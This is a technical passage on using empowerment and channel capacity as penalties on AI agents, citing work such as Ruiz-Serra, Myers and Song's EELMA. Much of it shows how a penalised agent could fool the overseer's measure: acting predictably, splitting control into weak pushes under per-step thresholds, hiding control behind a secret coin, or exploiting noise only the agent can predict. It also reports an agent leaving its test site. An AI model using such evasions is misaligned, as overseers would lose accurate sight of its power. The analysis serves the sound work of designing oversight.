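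The theorem uses closed-loop capacity, so it doesn't protect an overseer who computes the basic open-loop kind. Suppose a sign shows 0 or 1 at random, and a door then opens only if the agent presses the matching key. If the agent chooses a key before seeing the sign, the door opens half the time whichever key it chooses, so an overseer who computes open-loop empowerment over the door's final position gets zero bits. But an agent that looks at the sign first can control the door completely, so its closed-loop capacity is 1 bit.

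The other assumptions are more ordinary. The agent keeps one goal for a fixed number of steps, everyone can see the full state, and the goal affects everyone else's behaviour only through what the agent does. The last one is needed because an accomplice who already knew the goal could achieve it without the agent sending any bits.

The assumption that goals are disjoint is the hardest to meet in practice, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second bound that doesn't need it. This bound compares how often the agent satisfies the goal it is pursuing with how often it would satisfy a randomly chosen goal by luck. If there are four goals and every outcome satisfies two of them, 90% attainment requires 0.53 bits instead of 1.37. If a single outcome satisfies all four, it requires none. A large sum of money would serve almost any goal, so an agent may need very little capacity while it is still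 accumulating money, but it needs more when it starts choosing what to spend the money on.

### High capacity without attainment

High attainment of many goals requires high capacity, but high capacity doesn't imply any attainment. The person in the earlier example had 9 bits of capacity over useless switches and no attainable goal. With $m$ such switches and $T$ steps, the capacity over them is $T\log_2(m+1)$.

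The same example shows roughly how much capacity an agent could discard. Under the arrangement in which every goal is attainable, the person's goals are four rooms, and they can enter any one of them at any of three moments, or just wait. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. Reaching any of the four rooms with certainty requires only 2 bits, and the remaining 1.70 are choices about timing. An agent that could use both the switches and the rooms would have more than 9 bits, and it could give up all but 2 of them and still reach every goal. So Fano's bound limits how far the agent can lower its penalty without losing goals, but not how much of the initial penalty came from options it didn't need for those goals.

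In another counterexample, someone rewires the controls so that pursuing either of two goals delivers the other. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but attainment falls from 90% to zero. This badly hurts a human who keeps using the controls as before. The swap would be poor protection against an AI system that notices it, because the system can get the goal it wants by pursuing the other, just as a robot with a reversed switch can give the opposite command.

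These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated an agent in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a goal, and the agent always chose the action most likely to achieve its current goal. The four quantities were in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of capacity, the agent's behaviour carried 0.497 bits of information about its goal, and the floor was 0.274 bits.

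They then compared how the measures rank states, using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.75 between capacity and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between capacity and the floor. Capacity and revelation ranked the same state highest 58% of the time, and revelation and the floor 42% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

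The 0.58 is the figure that matters for a penalty. The floor in this simulation rises and falls with average attainment, so in about one pair of states in five, the agent attains more in the state with less capacity. A penalised agent that chose that state would get both a lower penalty and better control of its goals. According to the paper, the simulation was a favourable case for capacity because it had no useless outcomes and no scrambled controls.

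*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers the special case of an agent that makes a single choice, is fully rational, and has every possible outcome as a goal. This agent's capacity is at most the logarithm of the sum of its attainment probabilities. Together, this upper bound and Fano's lower bound give the range of average attainment that is compatible with a given capacity. With 1,024 goals and 4 bits of capacity, the range is 1.6% to 50%. An agent that can reach 16 of the goals with certainty and the rest not at all (the low end) gets the same penalty as one that has a 50% chance of reaching whichever goal it chooses (the high end).

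### One fixed goal

If there is only one goal, the observer has nothing to guess, and the bound is zero. An agent committed to a single harmful outcome therefore needs no capacity, as with the robot that welded its switch in the "off" position. Adding more goals to the list doesn't change this. An agent that always attains one goal out of four, and never the others, has an average attainment of 25%, which is the chance rate, so the bound is still zero.

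This is a serious gap, although agents with one final goal often need options along the way. Suppose a robot wants to disable an alarm, and the control box is in one of 1,024 rooms. Until it learns which one, it must be able to enter any of them to be sure of success, which requires 10 bits of capacity. Once it knows the room, it can give up access to the other 1,023 without hurting its plan. If it can also start the last stage in a way that it can't stop, it can give up the remaining capacity too. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from collecting general-purpose access, but is lowest when the robot knows exactly what it is about to do.

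The bound grows slowly with the number of goals. An agent that can reliably reach any of a million goals needs about 20 bits of capacity, only twice as many as an agent that can reliably reach any of a thousand.

### Many weak pushes

So far the agent has had one attempt, but an agent with poor control might try repeatedly and let the small effects add up. For example, a cart might be on a track with a stairwell to the right. Each push by the robot moves the cart one notch in the intended direction with probability 0.6, and one notch the other way with probability 0.4. After 101 pushes to the right, the cart is right of its starting point if most of the pushes worked, which happens about 98% of the time.

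Each weak push has a capacity of only 0.029 bits, but the capacities of 101 such pushes sum to about 2.9 bits. A single push that worked 98% of the time would have a capacity of about 0.86 bits. If the designer subtracts a penalty at every step, the robot's total penalty is over three times as large for the weak pushes as for one reliable push.

This is not peculiar to carts or to majorities. The converse of the channel coding theorem, which sets the limit on reliable communication, covers every way of combining repeated uses of a noisy channel. Suppose a sender wants to transmit one of $M$ equally likely messages, with error probability $\varepsilon$, through $n$ uses of a channel with capacity $C$. Then

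$$(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) \le nC.$$

The proof starts from Fano's inequality. For a two-way choice with 2% error, the left-hand side is about 0.84 bits, so any scheme needs at least 29 of the robot's weak pushes.

Making the pushes weaker doesn't help the robot either. If each push fails with probability $\tfrac12 - d$, the robot needs about $1.06/d^2$ pushes for 98% success, and for small $d$ each push has a capacity of about $2.89\,d^2$ bits. Multiplying the two cancels the $d^2$, so the total is about 3 bits however small $d$ gets. At an error rate of 49%, the robot needs more than 10,000 pushes at 0.0003 bits each. Noise lowers the penalty on one action faster than it lowers that action's reliability, because capacity shrinks with the square of $d$. But the number of pushes needed grows by the same factor, so the robot can't gain further by splitting an action into ever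 weaker ones.

The same limit applies if the robot watches the cart between pushes, because feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel whose errors are independent from one use to the next. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* includes Claude Shannon's 1956 proof of this. But feedback can reduce the average number of uses if the sender can stop early. Suppose there is a drop at each end of the track, ten notches from the start. The robot then gets the cart over the right-hand edge 98% of the time, after an average of 48 pushes. The total capacity falls to about 1.4 bits, which is still more than for one reliable push.

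The reliability of the pushes can even vary from state to state. As long as the next state depends only on the current state and action, each term in the directed information is at most the agent's one-step empowerment at that moment. The chain theorem then implies that the sum of those empowerments, averaged over the goals the agent might pursue, is at least the Fano floor.

However, the comparison with one reliable push makes the penalty look more effective than it is. A robot that kept a perfectly reliable pusher for all 101 steps would incur 101 bits of penalty, even if it pushed only once. By making the pusher unreliable, the robot reduces this penalty by 97% and still moves the cart to the right 98% of the time. So summing the penalty over steps prevents the robot from gaining reliable influence without being penalized, but the robot can still lower its penalty by replacing control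 it has at every step with control that takes many steps to exert.

A per-step threshold gives no protection against unreliable pushes. A designer might ignore small amounts of empowerment, because any useful agent has some, and penalise only steps on which it exceeds 0.05 bits. Each of the robot's pushes provides 0.029 bits, so none triggers the penalty, and neither would pushes with an error rate as low as 0.37. The robot can therefore keep pushing without penalty, and after 1,001 pushes the chance that the cart has ended up on the wrong side is below one in a billion. If the threshold applies instead to a total that resets after some longer period, the robot only has to wait for the reset. A lifetime limit below 0.84 bits would work, but it would also stop the robot from making even one two-way choice for its user with 98% reliability.

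## Measures taken from behaviour, and why predictable agents score low

The penalties discussed so far all use the agent's channel capacity. To compute that, an overseer has to know what each available action would do, including actions the agent never takes. Overseers of real systems are more likely to have logs of what the agent did and what happened next, from which they can compute the mutual information between actions and outcomes. But this is not the same as channel capacity, and an agent can lower it without giving up any control.

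An agent's policy can't change its true capacity, but it matters a great deal if the definition leaves out the maximum. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases by defining empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent in a given class can generate. If the class contains every possible agent, this is the closed-loop capacity. If it contains a single agent with a fixed policy, there is nothing to maximise, and empowerment is the directed information that agent actually generates.

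Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, introduced the name *effective empowerment* for a measure of this kind. They take the action $A_t$ in a state $s_t$ and a later state $S^+$, a random number of steps ahead, and compute

$$I(A_t;S^+\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(S^+\mid s_t,A_t)}{P(S^+\mid s_t)}\right],$$

where all the probabilities come from the policies that the agents really follow. They then sum this over time, giving later steps less weight. (Their goal was to train robots that increase a person's influence, so the actions in their formula are the person's.) They chose this measure partly for convenience, since a researcher can sample an agent's current behaviour but not the behaviour of every more powerful policy it might have followed.

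An overseer could try to recover the capacity by estimating each action's effects from the logs and then maximising over action distributions as usual. Salge and colleagues explain that this works only if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, someone has to intervene and set the actions. The logs also contain no evidence about actions the agent never takes.

### The entropy limit

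Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains once you have seen the outcome:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)\;\le\;H(A\mid s).$$

Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the entropy of the agent's actions, so a predictable agent scores low however much its actions affect the outcome.

If a robot has a perfectly reliable switch with two commands, the outcome identifies the command exactly. The effective empowerment is therefore the binary entropy $h(q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the robot gives the less common command.

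| Probability of the rarer command | Effective empowerment (bits) | True capacity (bits) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row the robot commands "on" every time and scores zero, although it could turn the switch off whenever it liked.

Randomness affects this measure in two opposite ways. If the robot tosses a coin to decide which command to give, its score goes up, because the outcome now reveals something that an observer couldn't have predicted. If the switch sometimes fails after the robot has given its command, the score goes down. With a failure rate of $e$, it is

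$$h\bigl(q(1-e)+(1-q)e\bigr)-h(e).$$

A robot that gives the rarer of two commands one time in ten scores 0.469 bits with a perfect switch and 0.211 bits with a switch that fails one time in ten. A robot that always gives the same command scores zero with either switch, so it cannot lower its score by damaging the switch.

The score also depends on where the overseer records the action. Suppose the robot always commands "on", but an unreliable motor pushes the switch the wrong way 10% of the time. An overseer who logs the command gets zero bits, while one who logs the motor's movement gets 0.469, because the switch always follows that movement. So noise can lower the score only if it enters after the recorded action, and the same noise can raise the score if it enters before.

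In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use the entropy limit to train coding assistants. They argue that a programmer writing boilerplate has low empowerment because the next words are easy to predict. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code is, and trains the assistant to write the predictable stretches and stop when the code becomes hard to predict. In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred the resulting assistant to a baseline.

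That seems a sensible use of the measure, since few people want to type boilerplate, but it would be a much worse way to measure power. Suppose a programmer has typed most of a command that deletes a company's database. The last few characters are entirely predictable, so they carry almost no bits, but the programmer can still save the database by not typing them.

### A penalty that a decisive agent can ignore

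If a designer penalises effective empowerment instead of capacity, a robot that receives $U$ when the switch is on can command "on" every time. It then gets all of $U$ and incurs no penalty, whatever the weight $\lambda$. Under the capacity penalty, the robot with $U=\lambda$ had to accept a success rate of two thirds.

The switch example generalises. In any finite environment where the agent observes the full state and maximises discounted reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, which is a standard result in reinforcement learning. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so once the state is known, the action carries no further information and the effective empowerment is zero in every state. The penalty is never negative, so no policy can do better than this one on the penalised objective. An optimal agent can therefore behave exactly as it would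 have without the penalty.

The argument requires the overseer to condition on everything the agent reacts to. Suppose a delivery robot turns left or right depending on the address on its parcel. If the logs include the address, the turn is predictable and scores zero, but otherwise it looks like a free choice and can score up to one bit.

An agent's goal is often missing from the logs in the same way. In a remark on deterministic pursuit, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if an agent's behaviour is deterministic once you know its goal, its actions generate no directed information beyond what they reveal about the goal. With $N$ possible goals, that is at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however large the capacity. They regard this as the typical case, on the grounds that rational pursuit tends towards deterministic policies. They call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite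 activities", because the first requires randomness and the second tends to avoid it.

The number of different behaviours also matters. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, the agent's behaviour carried most of the bits that its capacity allowed, but only because its goal varied. They note that the same agent with one fixed goal would have generated zero bits in every state.

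So the chain theorem from the previous section doesn't help an overseer whose logs cover only one goal, even if the agent could have achieved many others.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, give a worked example with two states and two actions. In one state the agent's action determines whether it stays or leaves, and in the other the agent has no control. They were studying *plasticity*, Abel and colleagues' name for the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. The policy they found by maximising plasticity always leaves the controllable state. Scored on its own behaviour, it has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, even though the agent could have stayed. The policy that maximises empowerment in the same environment is random. In the controllable state, it chooses to stay two thirds of the time, and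 in the other it picks each action with equal probability.

The example also shows that a predictable agent needn't be passive. Lucas and Precup's agent responds to its situation at every step, so its plasticity is high. It scores zero on empowerment because an observer who knows the state also knows what the agent will do.

### Scoring language model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) presents EELMA, a practical method for estimating the effective empowerment of language models that browse websites or use software tools. The method is meant to measure general capability without requiring anyone to write tasks and mark the answers.

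Part of their reason for expecting such a measure to work is a theorem from Myers and colleagues. It assumes that the agent favours better actions, that rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, and that every state is reachable. For long enough horizons, it then gives

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $J$ is the agent's average reward over possible goals (with a bonus for randomness in Song and colleagues' version), $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, and $e$ is 2.718. A high score therefore guarantees a certain level of average performance. For a penalty, the inequality points the wrong way. An agent with a very high $J$ can satisfy it with a score of zero, so forcing the score down doesn't force performance down.

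EELMA works from recorded runs. It takes an observation, the action that followed, and another observation from a random number of steps later. A pretrained text encoder turns each of these into a list of numbers, so that differently worded descriptions of the same situation should end up close together. Song and colleagues then train two scoring functions to pick out the real later observation from a set of decoys, which come from other runs. One function uses only the current observation $o_t$, and the other also uses the action $a_t$. The estimate is the average difference between the scores they give to the real later observation $o_*$:

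$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(o_t,a_t)^\top\psi(o_*)-\phi(o_t)^\top\psi(o_*)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the trained networks. The difference measures how much knowing the action improves predictions of what happens later. If the current observation fully determines the action, knowing the action doesn't help, so the estimate should be close to zero.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games, a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, which were small enough to compute effective empowerment directly by counting. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94. The scores also made intuitive sense. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, one with a way out scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored higher still. However, the direct calculation was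 also based on the agents' own behaviour, so the test shows that EELMA estimates effective empowerment well, but not that it estimates capacity.

They also reworded the observations so that the same state appeared in many phrasings. Simple counting then became very inaccurate, because it counts every new sentence as a new state. EELMA stayed accurate in the grid, but its results for the Tower of Hanoi are hard to reconcile. The main results give a typical error of 0.127 bits per state, while an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average is 0.295. If the appendix is right, rewording alone can remove more than 90% of the score.

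When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to use *chain-of-thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves didn't change, so the true capacity stayed the same. Rewards also fell, which suggests that these agents had become worse at getting things done. But an agent that planned well and acted predictably would also score low, and the overseer couldn't tell the two apart from the score alone.

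### Gaps between the score and control

Song and colleagues measured their agents' empowerment but didn't train any agent for or against the score. They leave that training to future work and warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the metric. Their results therefore can't show whether a penalised agent would learn to evade the penalty, though they do show how far the score can differ from useful control when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

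The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of mock websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four types of site, the score tracked reward closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

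The reward in these comparisons counts quick successes for more than slow ones. If you look at how many tasks each model completed, the match is worse. These are the figures for the mock version of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.42 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.39 |

The most successful of these three models, o3, had the lowest score, although its gap to GPT-4o-mini is small enough to be noise. A penalty based on this score would have penalised GPT-4o nearly twice as heavily as o3. Song and colleagues don't report how predictable each model's actions were, so it isn't clear whether predictability explains the difference.

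Qwen2.5-32B had the opposite problem on the same site. It performed poorly but scored about as high as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs it left the mock website, most often for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it reached there inflated its score. This is clearly an error in a measure of capability, but less clearly one in a measure of power, since an overseer might well want to know that an agent has left its test environment. However, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that has found something dangerous to control from one that is lost.

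Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline requests, empowerment scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, as did rewards. On retail requests, where the models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. The action therefore predicted the response very well, even though the calls achieved nothing. A penalised agent that stopped making these calls would lower its score while becoming better at the task, much like the robot that jammed nine lamp switches and kept control of the substation.

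The result that comes closest to measuring power is a study of logging in. Song and colleagues changed the administration site of the mock shop so that agents no longer started out logged in, and had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did in 182 attempts, and neither did GPT-4o without memory in 20. For the successful model, typing valid credentials had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. No one had told EELMA that logging in was important, so this is fairly impressive. (True mutual information can't be negative. The negative figure comes from errors in the estimate, which must average at least 0.094 bits for the invalid attempts.)

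Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to spot agents that are gaining access to restricted systems. A simplified version of the login study shows why the entropy limit is a problem for this proposal. Suppose an agent at the login page ends up either logged in or not, and nothing else affects its future. If it logs in with probability $p$, the score for logging in is $\log_2(1/p)$. That is 0.415 bits at GPT-4o's success rate of 75%, 0.014 bits at a rate of 99%, and zero for an agent that always logs in. The overseer could reduce this problem by comparing each agent with a mixed group of agents, some of which fail to log in. If the comparison uses only the agent's own past behaviour, a login stands out when it is unusual for that agent, so an agent that takes administrator access at every opportunity doesn't stand out.

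## Control that the measurer's model leaves out

An overseer can avoid the entropy limit by going back to capacity, which counts actions the agent could take but never does. But the overseer has to compute capacity from a model of the world, which may leave out things the agent knows. If it does, the computed capacity can be zero while the agent has complete control, without the agent having to damage anything.

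### A secret coin

Suppose a robot's switch has a coin inside it. Before each command the coin lands on $k=0$ or $k=1$ with equal probability, and the switch then moves to

$$S' = A \oplus k,$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The switch therefore obeys the robot when $k=0$ and does the opposite when $k=1$. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, uses the same set-up to show how much empowerment can depend on context. For someone who doesn't know $k$, the switch ends up on half the time whatever the command, so the mutual information is zero. Given $k$, the position identifies the command exactly, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

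That 1 bit doesn't mean that the robot controls the switch, because control also depends on who knows $k$. In this table, capacity is the most the overseer could learn about the robot's choice from the switch's position and anything the overseer already knows.

| Who knows $k$ before the command | Capacity (bits) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only the overseer | 1 | 0 |
| Only the robot | 1 | 1 |
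| Both | 1 | 1 |

If only the overseer knows $k$, it can infer the command from the position, but the robot can't choose where it ends up. If only the robot knows $k$, it can reach any position it wants every time by commanding that position XOR $k$. Capdepuy didn't need to separate these cases because in ordinary empowerment the same agent acts and reads the result. With a penalty, the overseer reads the result, so the robot alone can know $k$.

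An overseer whose model treats $k$ as noise reports 0 bits in every row. A robot with a perfect switch could therefore install the coin, keep the results to itself, and cut its measured empowerment from 1 bit to 0 without losing any control. With real actuator noise, the robot always lost some control when it lowered its measured empowerment. The Fano bound doesn't prevent this evasion because it applies to the true capacity, which is still 1 bit once $k$ is part of the state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone involved sees the full state.

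The arithmetic is the same as for the one-time pad, a cipher that XORs each bit of a message with a key bit. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the encrypted text carries no information about the message if the key is random, secret and never reused. He also proved that this perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message.

A similar limit applies to control. Suppose the overseer computes a capacity of zero, so that its prediction $q(s')$ for the next state is the same for every action. This prediction is an average over the possible secrets, so

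$$p(s'\mid a,k)\le \frac{q(s')}{p(k)}.$$

For someone who knows $k$, each action's outcomes can then diverge from $q$ by at most $\log_2\frac{1}{p(k)}$ bits. By the inequality used earlier for heavy-tailed harms, the same bound applies to the capacity given $k$. The bound's average over $k$ is the entropy $H(k)$, so a robot can't completely hide more bits of control than it has secret bits.

A secret coin flip hides less when it is reused. If the coin is flipped only once, the switch changes position from one step to the next exactly when the command changes. An overseer who analyses $n$ positions together therefore finds $n-1$ bits, but one who computes the capacity separately for each step still gets zero.

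Hiding *part* of the control takes much less secret information. Suppose a panel has two banks of 1,024 buttons, and the buttons in each bank correspond to the same 1,024 outcomes. One bank works perfectly, the other produces outcomes at random, and a secret coin toss determines which is which. A robot that knows the result of the toss has 10 bits of capacity. For an overseer who doesn't, each button works about half the time and the capacity is 4.0 bits, so one secret bit hides six bits of control.

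### What an overseer could find out about the coin

To get the right answer, the overseer would have to include $k$ and the fact that the robot knows it in its model. This is feasible if the coin is a random number generator that the overseer runs and can log, but it may not be if the robot computes $k$ privately or has noticed a pattern in something the overseer models as random.

No amount of data on commands and positions would reveal the problem to the overseer. If someone tries the commands without regard to $k$, the switch is on half the time after either one. A switch that flips at random and isn't connected to the robot would produce the same records.

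The robot does leave evidence when it uses its control. According to the overseer's model, the switch should be on about half the time. If the robot uses its control to have the switch on for 20 mornings in a row, the model gives that a probability of about one in a million, so the overseer has good reason to doubt the model. But a robot that uses its control only once produces an outcome to which the model gave about a 50% chance.

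The overseer might try to be cautious. Salge and colleagues give an ordering, which Capdepuy proved with Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}\le\mathfrak{E}(K)\le\mathfrak{E}(R).$$

The first term is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about the world's current state. The second is the average empowerment of an agent that knows some context $K$, and the third is the average for one that knows the whole state $R$. A penalty on $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ would cover anything the robot might know, so the secret coin wouldn't reduce the penalty.

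The overseer can't compute $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ from the probabilities of each outcome given each action. The switch with the secret coin and the disconnected switch have identical probabilities, but $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ is 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second. An overseer that always assumed the worst would penalize a robot for a switch even after the robot had cut its wire. To tell the two switches apart, the overseer needs some knowledge of the mechanism, which it could get, for instance, by opening the switch.

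### Noise that the agent can predict

The robot doesn't need to install a coin if the world already contains noise that it can predict and the overseer can't. Gelfand and Pinsker worked out the general theory in 1980, for a sender who knows the noise in advance and a receiver who doesn't. If $K$ is the known noise, $X$ the signal and $Y$ what the receiver gets, the capacity is

$$C=\max_{p(u,x\mid k)}\bigl[I(U;Y)-I(U;K)\bigr].$$

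The auxiliary variable $U$ represents what the sender is trying to communicate. The first term is how much the receiver learns about $U$, and the second is how much the sender loses by having to fit $U$ to the noise. In the switch example, $U$ is the position the robot wants. The receiver learns it exactly, and $U$ doesn't depend on the coin, so the capacity is $1-0=1$ bit.

Max Costa's 1983 paper "Writing on Dirty Paper" describes someone writing with limited ink on a sheet covered in dirt, for a reader who can't tell dirt from ink. Costa proved that if the dirt and the remaining noise are both Gaussian, a writer who can see the dirt can convey as much as on clean paper, however dirty the sheet is.

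Take the robot that pushes a crate about 10 metres against noise of 1 metre, which has a capacity of 3.33 bits. Now add gusts of wind that move the crate with a standard deviation of 100 metres. An overseer who treats the gusts as noise computes

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{100}{10{,}000+1}\right)\approx 0.007\text{ bits}.$$

If the robot knows the gusts in advance over a long series of pushes, its capacity is still 3.33 bits, more than 450 times what the overseer reports.

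The robot's real influence grows far less. The robot is far too weak to cancel a typical gust, so it gets its bits by adapting to the wind, roughly by nudging the crate to the nearest of many scattered spots that all stand for the same message. When only the side of a line on which the crate ends up matters, a robot that can't predict the gusts has a control gap of about 0.08. A robot with the same average-strength limit that can predict them can save its effort for gusts that leave the crate close to the line, which raises its control gap to about a third. The overseer has therefore underestimated the robot's influence by a factor of about four, which is still a serious error.

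An overseer with weather instruments as good as the robot's could correct the empowerment estimate, but it would also need to know how well the robot forecasts. An agent that predicts better than its overseer will always have some control that the overseer attributes to chance.

The missing fact can also be as simple as the agent's own position. Capdepuy describes a corridor of three cells, in which an agent can move left, move right or stay. At either end it has 1 bit of empowerment, since it can only stay or step away from the wall. But a measurer who knows only that the agent is equally likely to be at either end would calculate 0.58 bits. If the agent then moves left twice, it must be at the left end wherever it started, and both calculations give 1 bit.

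### Plans that react to events

An overseer can underestimate an agent's control even if the agent has no secrets. In the earlier example, a door opens only if the agent presses the key matching a random sign. Even if the overseer knows all about the sign and can see it, the open-loop calculation gives zero bits, because it leaves out the agent's ability to look before pressing. If the agent has to match ten signs in a row, any fixed script has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the door, while an agent that watches the signs can open it whenever it chooses.

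The measurer can fix this by letting the agent react and using Massey's directed information. Massey showed that directed information never exceeds ordinary mutual information and equals it when there is no feedback. Here, an agent that always presses the matching key generates 1 bit of mutual information by copying the sign, but no directed information. An agent that sometimes opens the door and sometimes doesn't can reach the closed-loop capacity of 1 bit.

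In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would take much more computation. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes a case in which it makes a large difference. A simulated robot moves on a grid with a narrow three-step bridge, water on both sides, and an open area beyond. Wind sometimes pushes the robot to a random neighbouring cell, and if it falls in the water, it can't do anything afterwards. The robot often falls in if it follows a script, but it can use feedback about its position to correct its course.

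As the robot moves onto the bridge, its open-loop empowerment drops and recovers only after the halfway point, while its closed-loop empowerment rises steadily all the way across. Without wind, the two measures agree everywhere. Tiomkin and colleagues wanted robots that *seek* empowerment, so the dip is a problem for them because it keeps the robot from crossing. A robot penalised for open-loop empowerment could lower its penalty by stepping onto the bridge, even though it would be gaining control by the closed-loop measure.

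Their measure, *process empowerment*, is

$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0)=\max I(S_{T+1};\,S_1,\dots,S_T,\,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0),$$

where the maximum is over all policies that may react to what has happened so far. It includes the intermediate states alongside the actions, so it also counts influence that comes from the environment, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. They kept this form because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

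Process empowerment can count prediction as control, which is a drawback for a penalty. If a coin lands in view of a robot and a lamp copies the coin one step later, the robot's process empowerment is 1 bit because the coin predicts the lamp. Yet the robot has only one action and controls nothing. Covering the coin would remove this bit without reducing the robot's control. Directed information is zero even when the coin is uncovered, so it is the better basis for a penalty.

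To use either measure, the overseer needs a model of what the agent can observe and when. It can have one for public events like the sign. The computation is harder. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 open-loop scripts of ten steps, but about $10^{308}$ deterministic plans that react to the observations. The algorithm of Tiomkin and colleagues avoids enumerating the plans, but it needs action probabilities for every possible history, about 350,000 of them in this small example.

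### Bits that arrive too late

Even a correct closed-loop capacity can misjudge control, because it doesn't take account of how soon the bits arrive. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, study the problem of keeping an unstable system near a target:

$$X_{t+1}=\lambda X_t+U_t+W_t.$$

$X$ is the distance from the target, $U$ is the controller's correction and $W$ is a small disturbance. In this subsection, $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, not the penalty weight. With $\lambda=1.5$, any error grows by half at each step unless the controller corrects it. The controller gets its information from a sensor through a noisy link.

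If the link's capacity is below $\log_2\lambda$, here 0.585 bits per step, then stabilising the system is impossible except in some contrived cases. Capacity therefore does set a minimum, much as Fano's inequality does for reaching many goals. Above that minimum, it can rank two links in the wrong order:

- A link that carries one bit per step without error has a capacity of 1 bit. The sensor reports which side of the target the system is on, and the controller pushes 1.5 units the other way. If the disturbance is never more than half a unit, the system stays within 2 units of the target forever.
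- A link that carries a number with unlimited precision, but loses it half the time, has infinite capacity. With this link the mean *squared* distance grows without limit. A loss multiplies the squared error by $1.5^2=2.25$ and happens half the time, and $2.25\times\tfrac12$ is greater than 1.

The average distance does stay bounded in the second case, because $1.5\times\tfrac12$ is less than 1. So whether the link is good enough depends on how much you mind rare, very large errors.

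The unreliable part could also be a motor. One motor might have unlimited settings but ignore half its commands, while another has only two settings but always responds. The same calculations apply, and the two-setting motor keeps the system under much tighter control. A penalised robot would swap the unreliable motor for the two-setting one, because its penalty would fall from infinity to 1 bit per step and its control would improve. No one has misled the overseer, and the computed capacities are correct.

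Sahai and Mitter's alternative is *anytime capacity*. The receiver has to keep revising its estimates of all past messages, and the chance of any remaining error in messages more than $d$ steps old must fall at least as fast as $2^{-\alpha d}$, up to a constant. The anytime capacity $C_{\text{any}}(\alpha)$ is the highest rate at which the link can meet that standard. They proved that keeping the average of $|X|^\eta$ bounded requires

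$$C_{\text{any}}(\eta\log_2\lambda)\ge\log_2\lambda,$$

if the sender can see what the receiver got. For the mean square, $\eta=2$, so the link needs an $\alpha$ of 1.17. The link that loses half its messages has a $2^{-d}$ chance of losing $d$ in a row, so its $\alpha$ is 1 at best, which is too low. For the average distance, $\eta=1$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.585 is enough.

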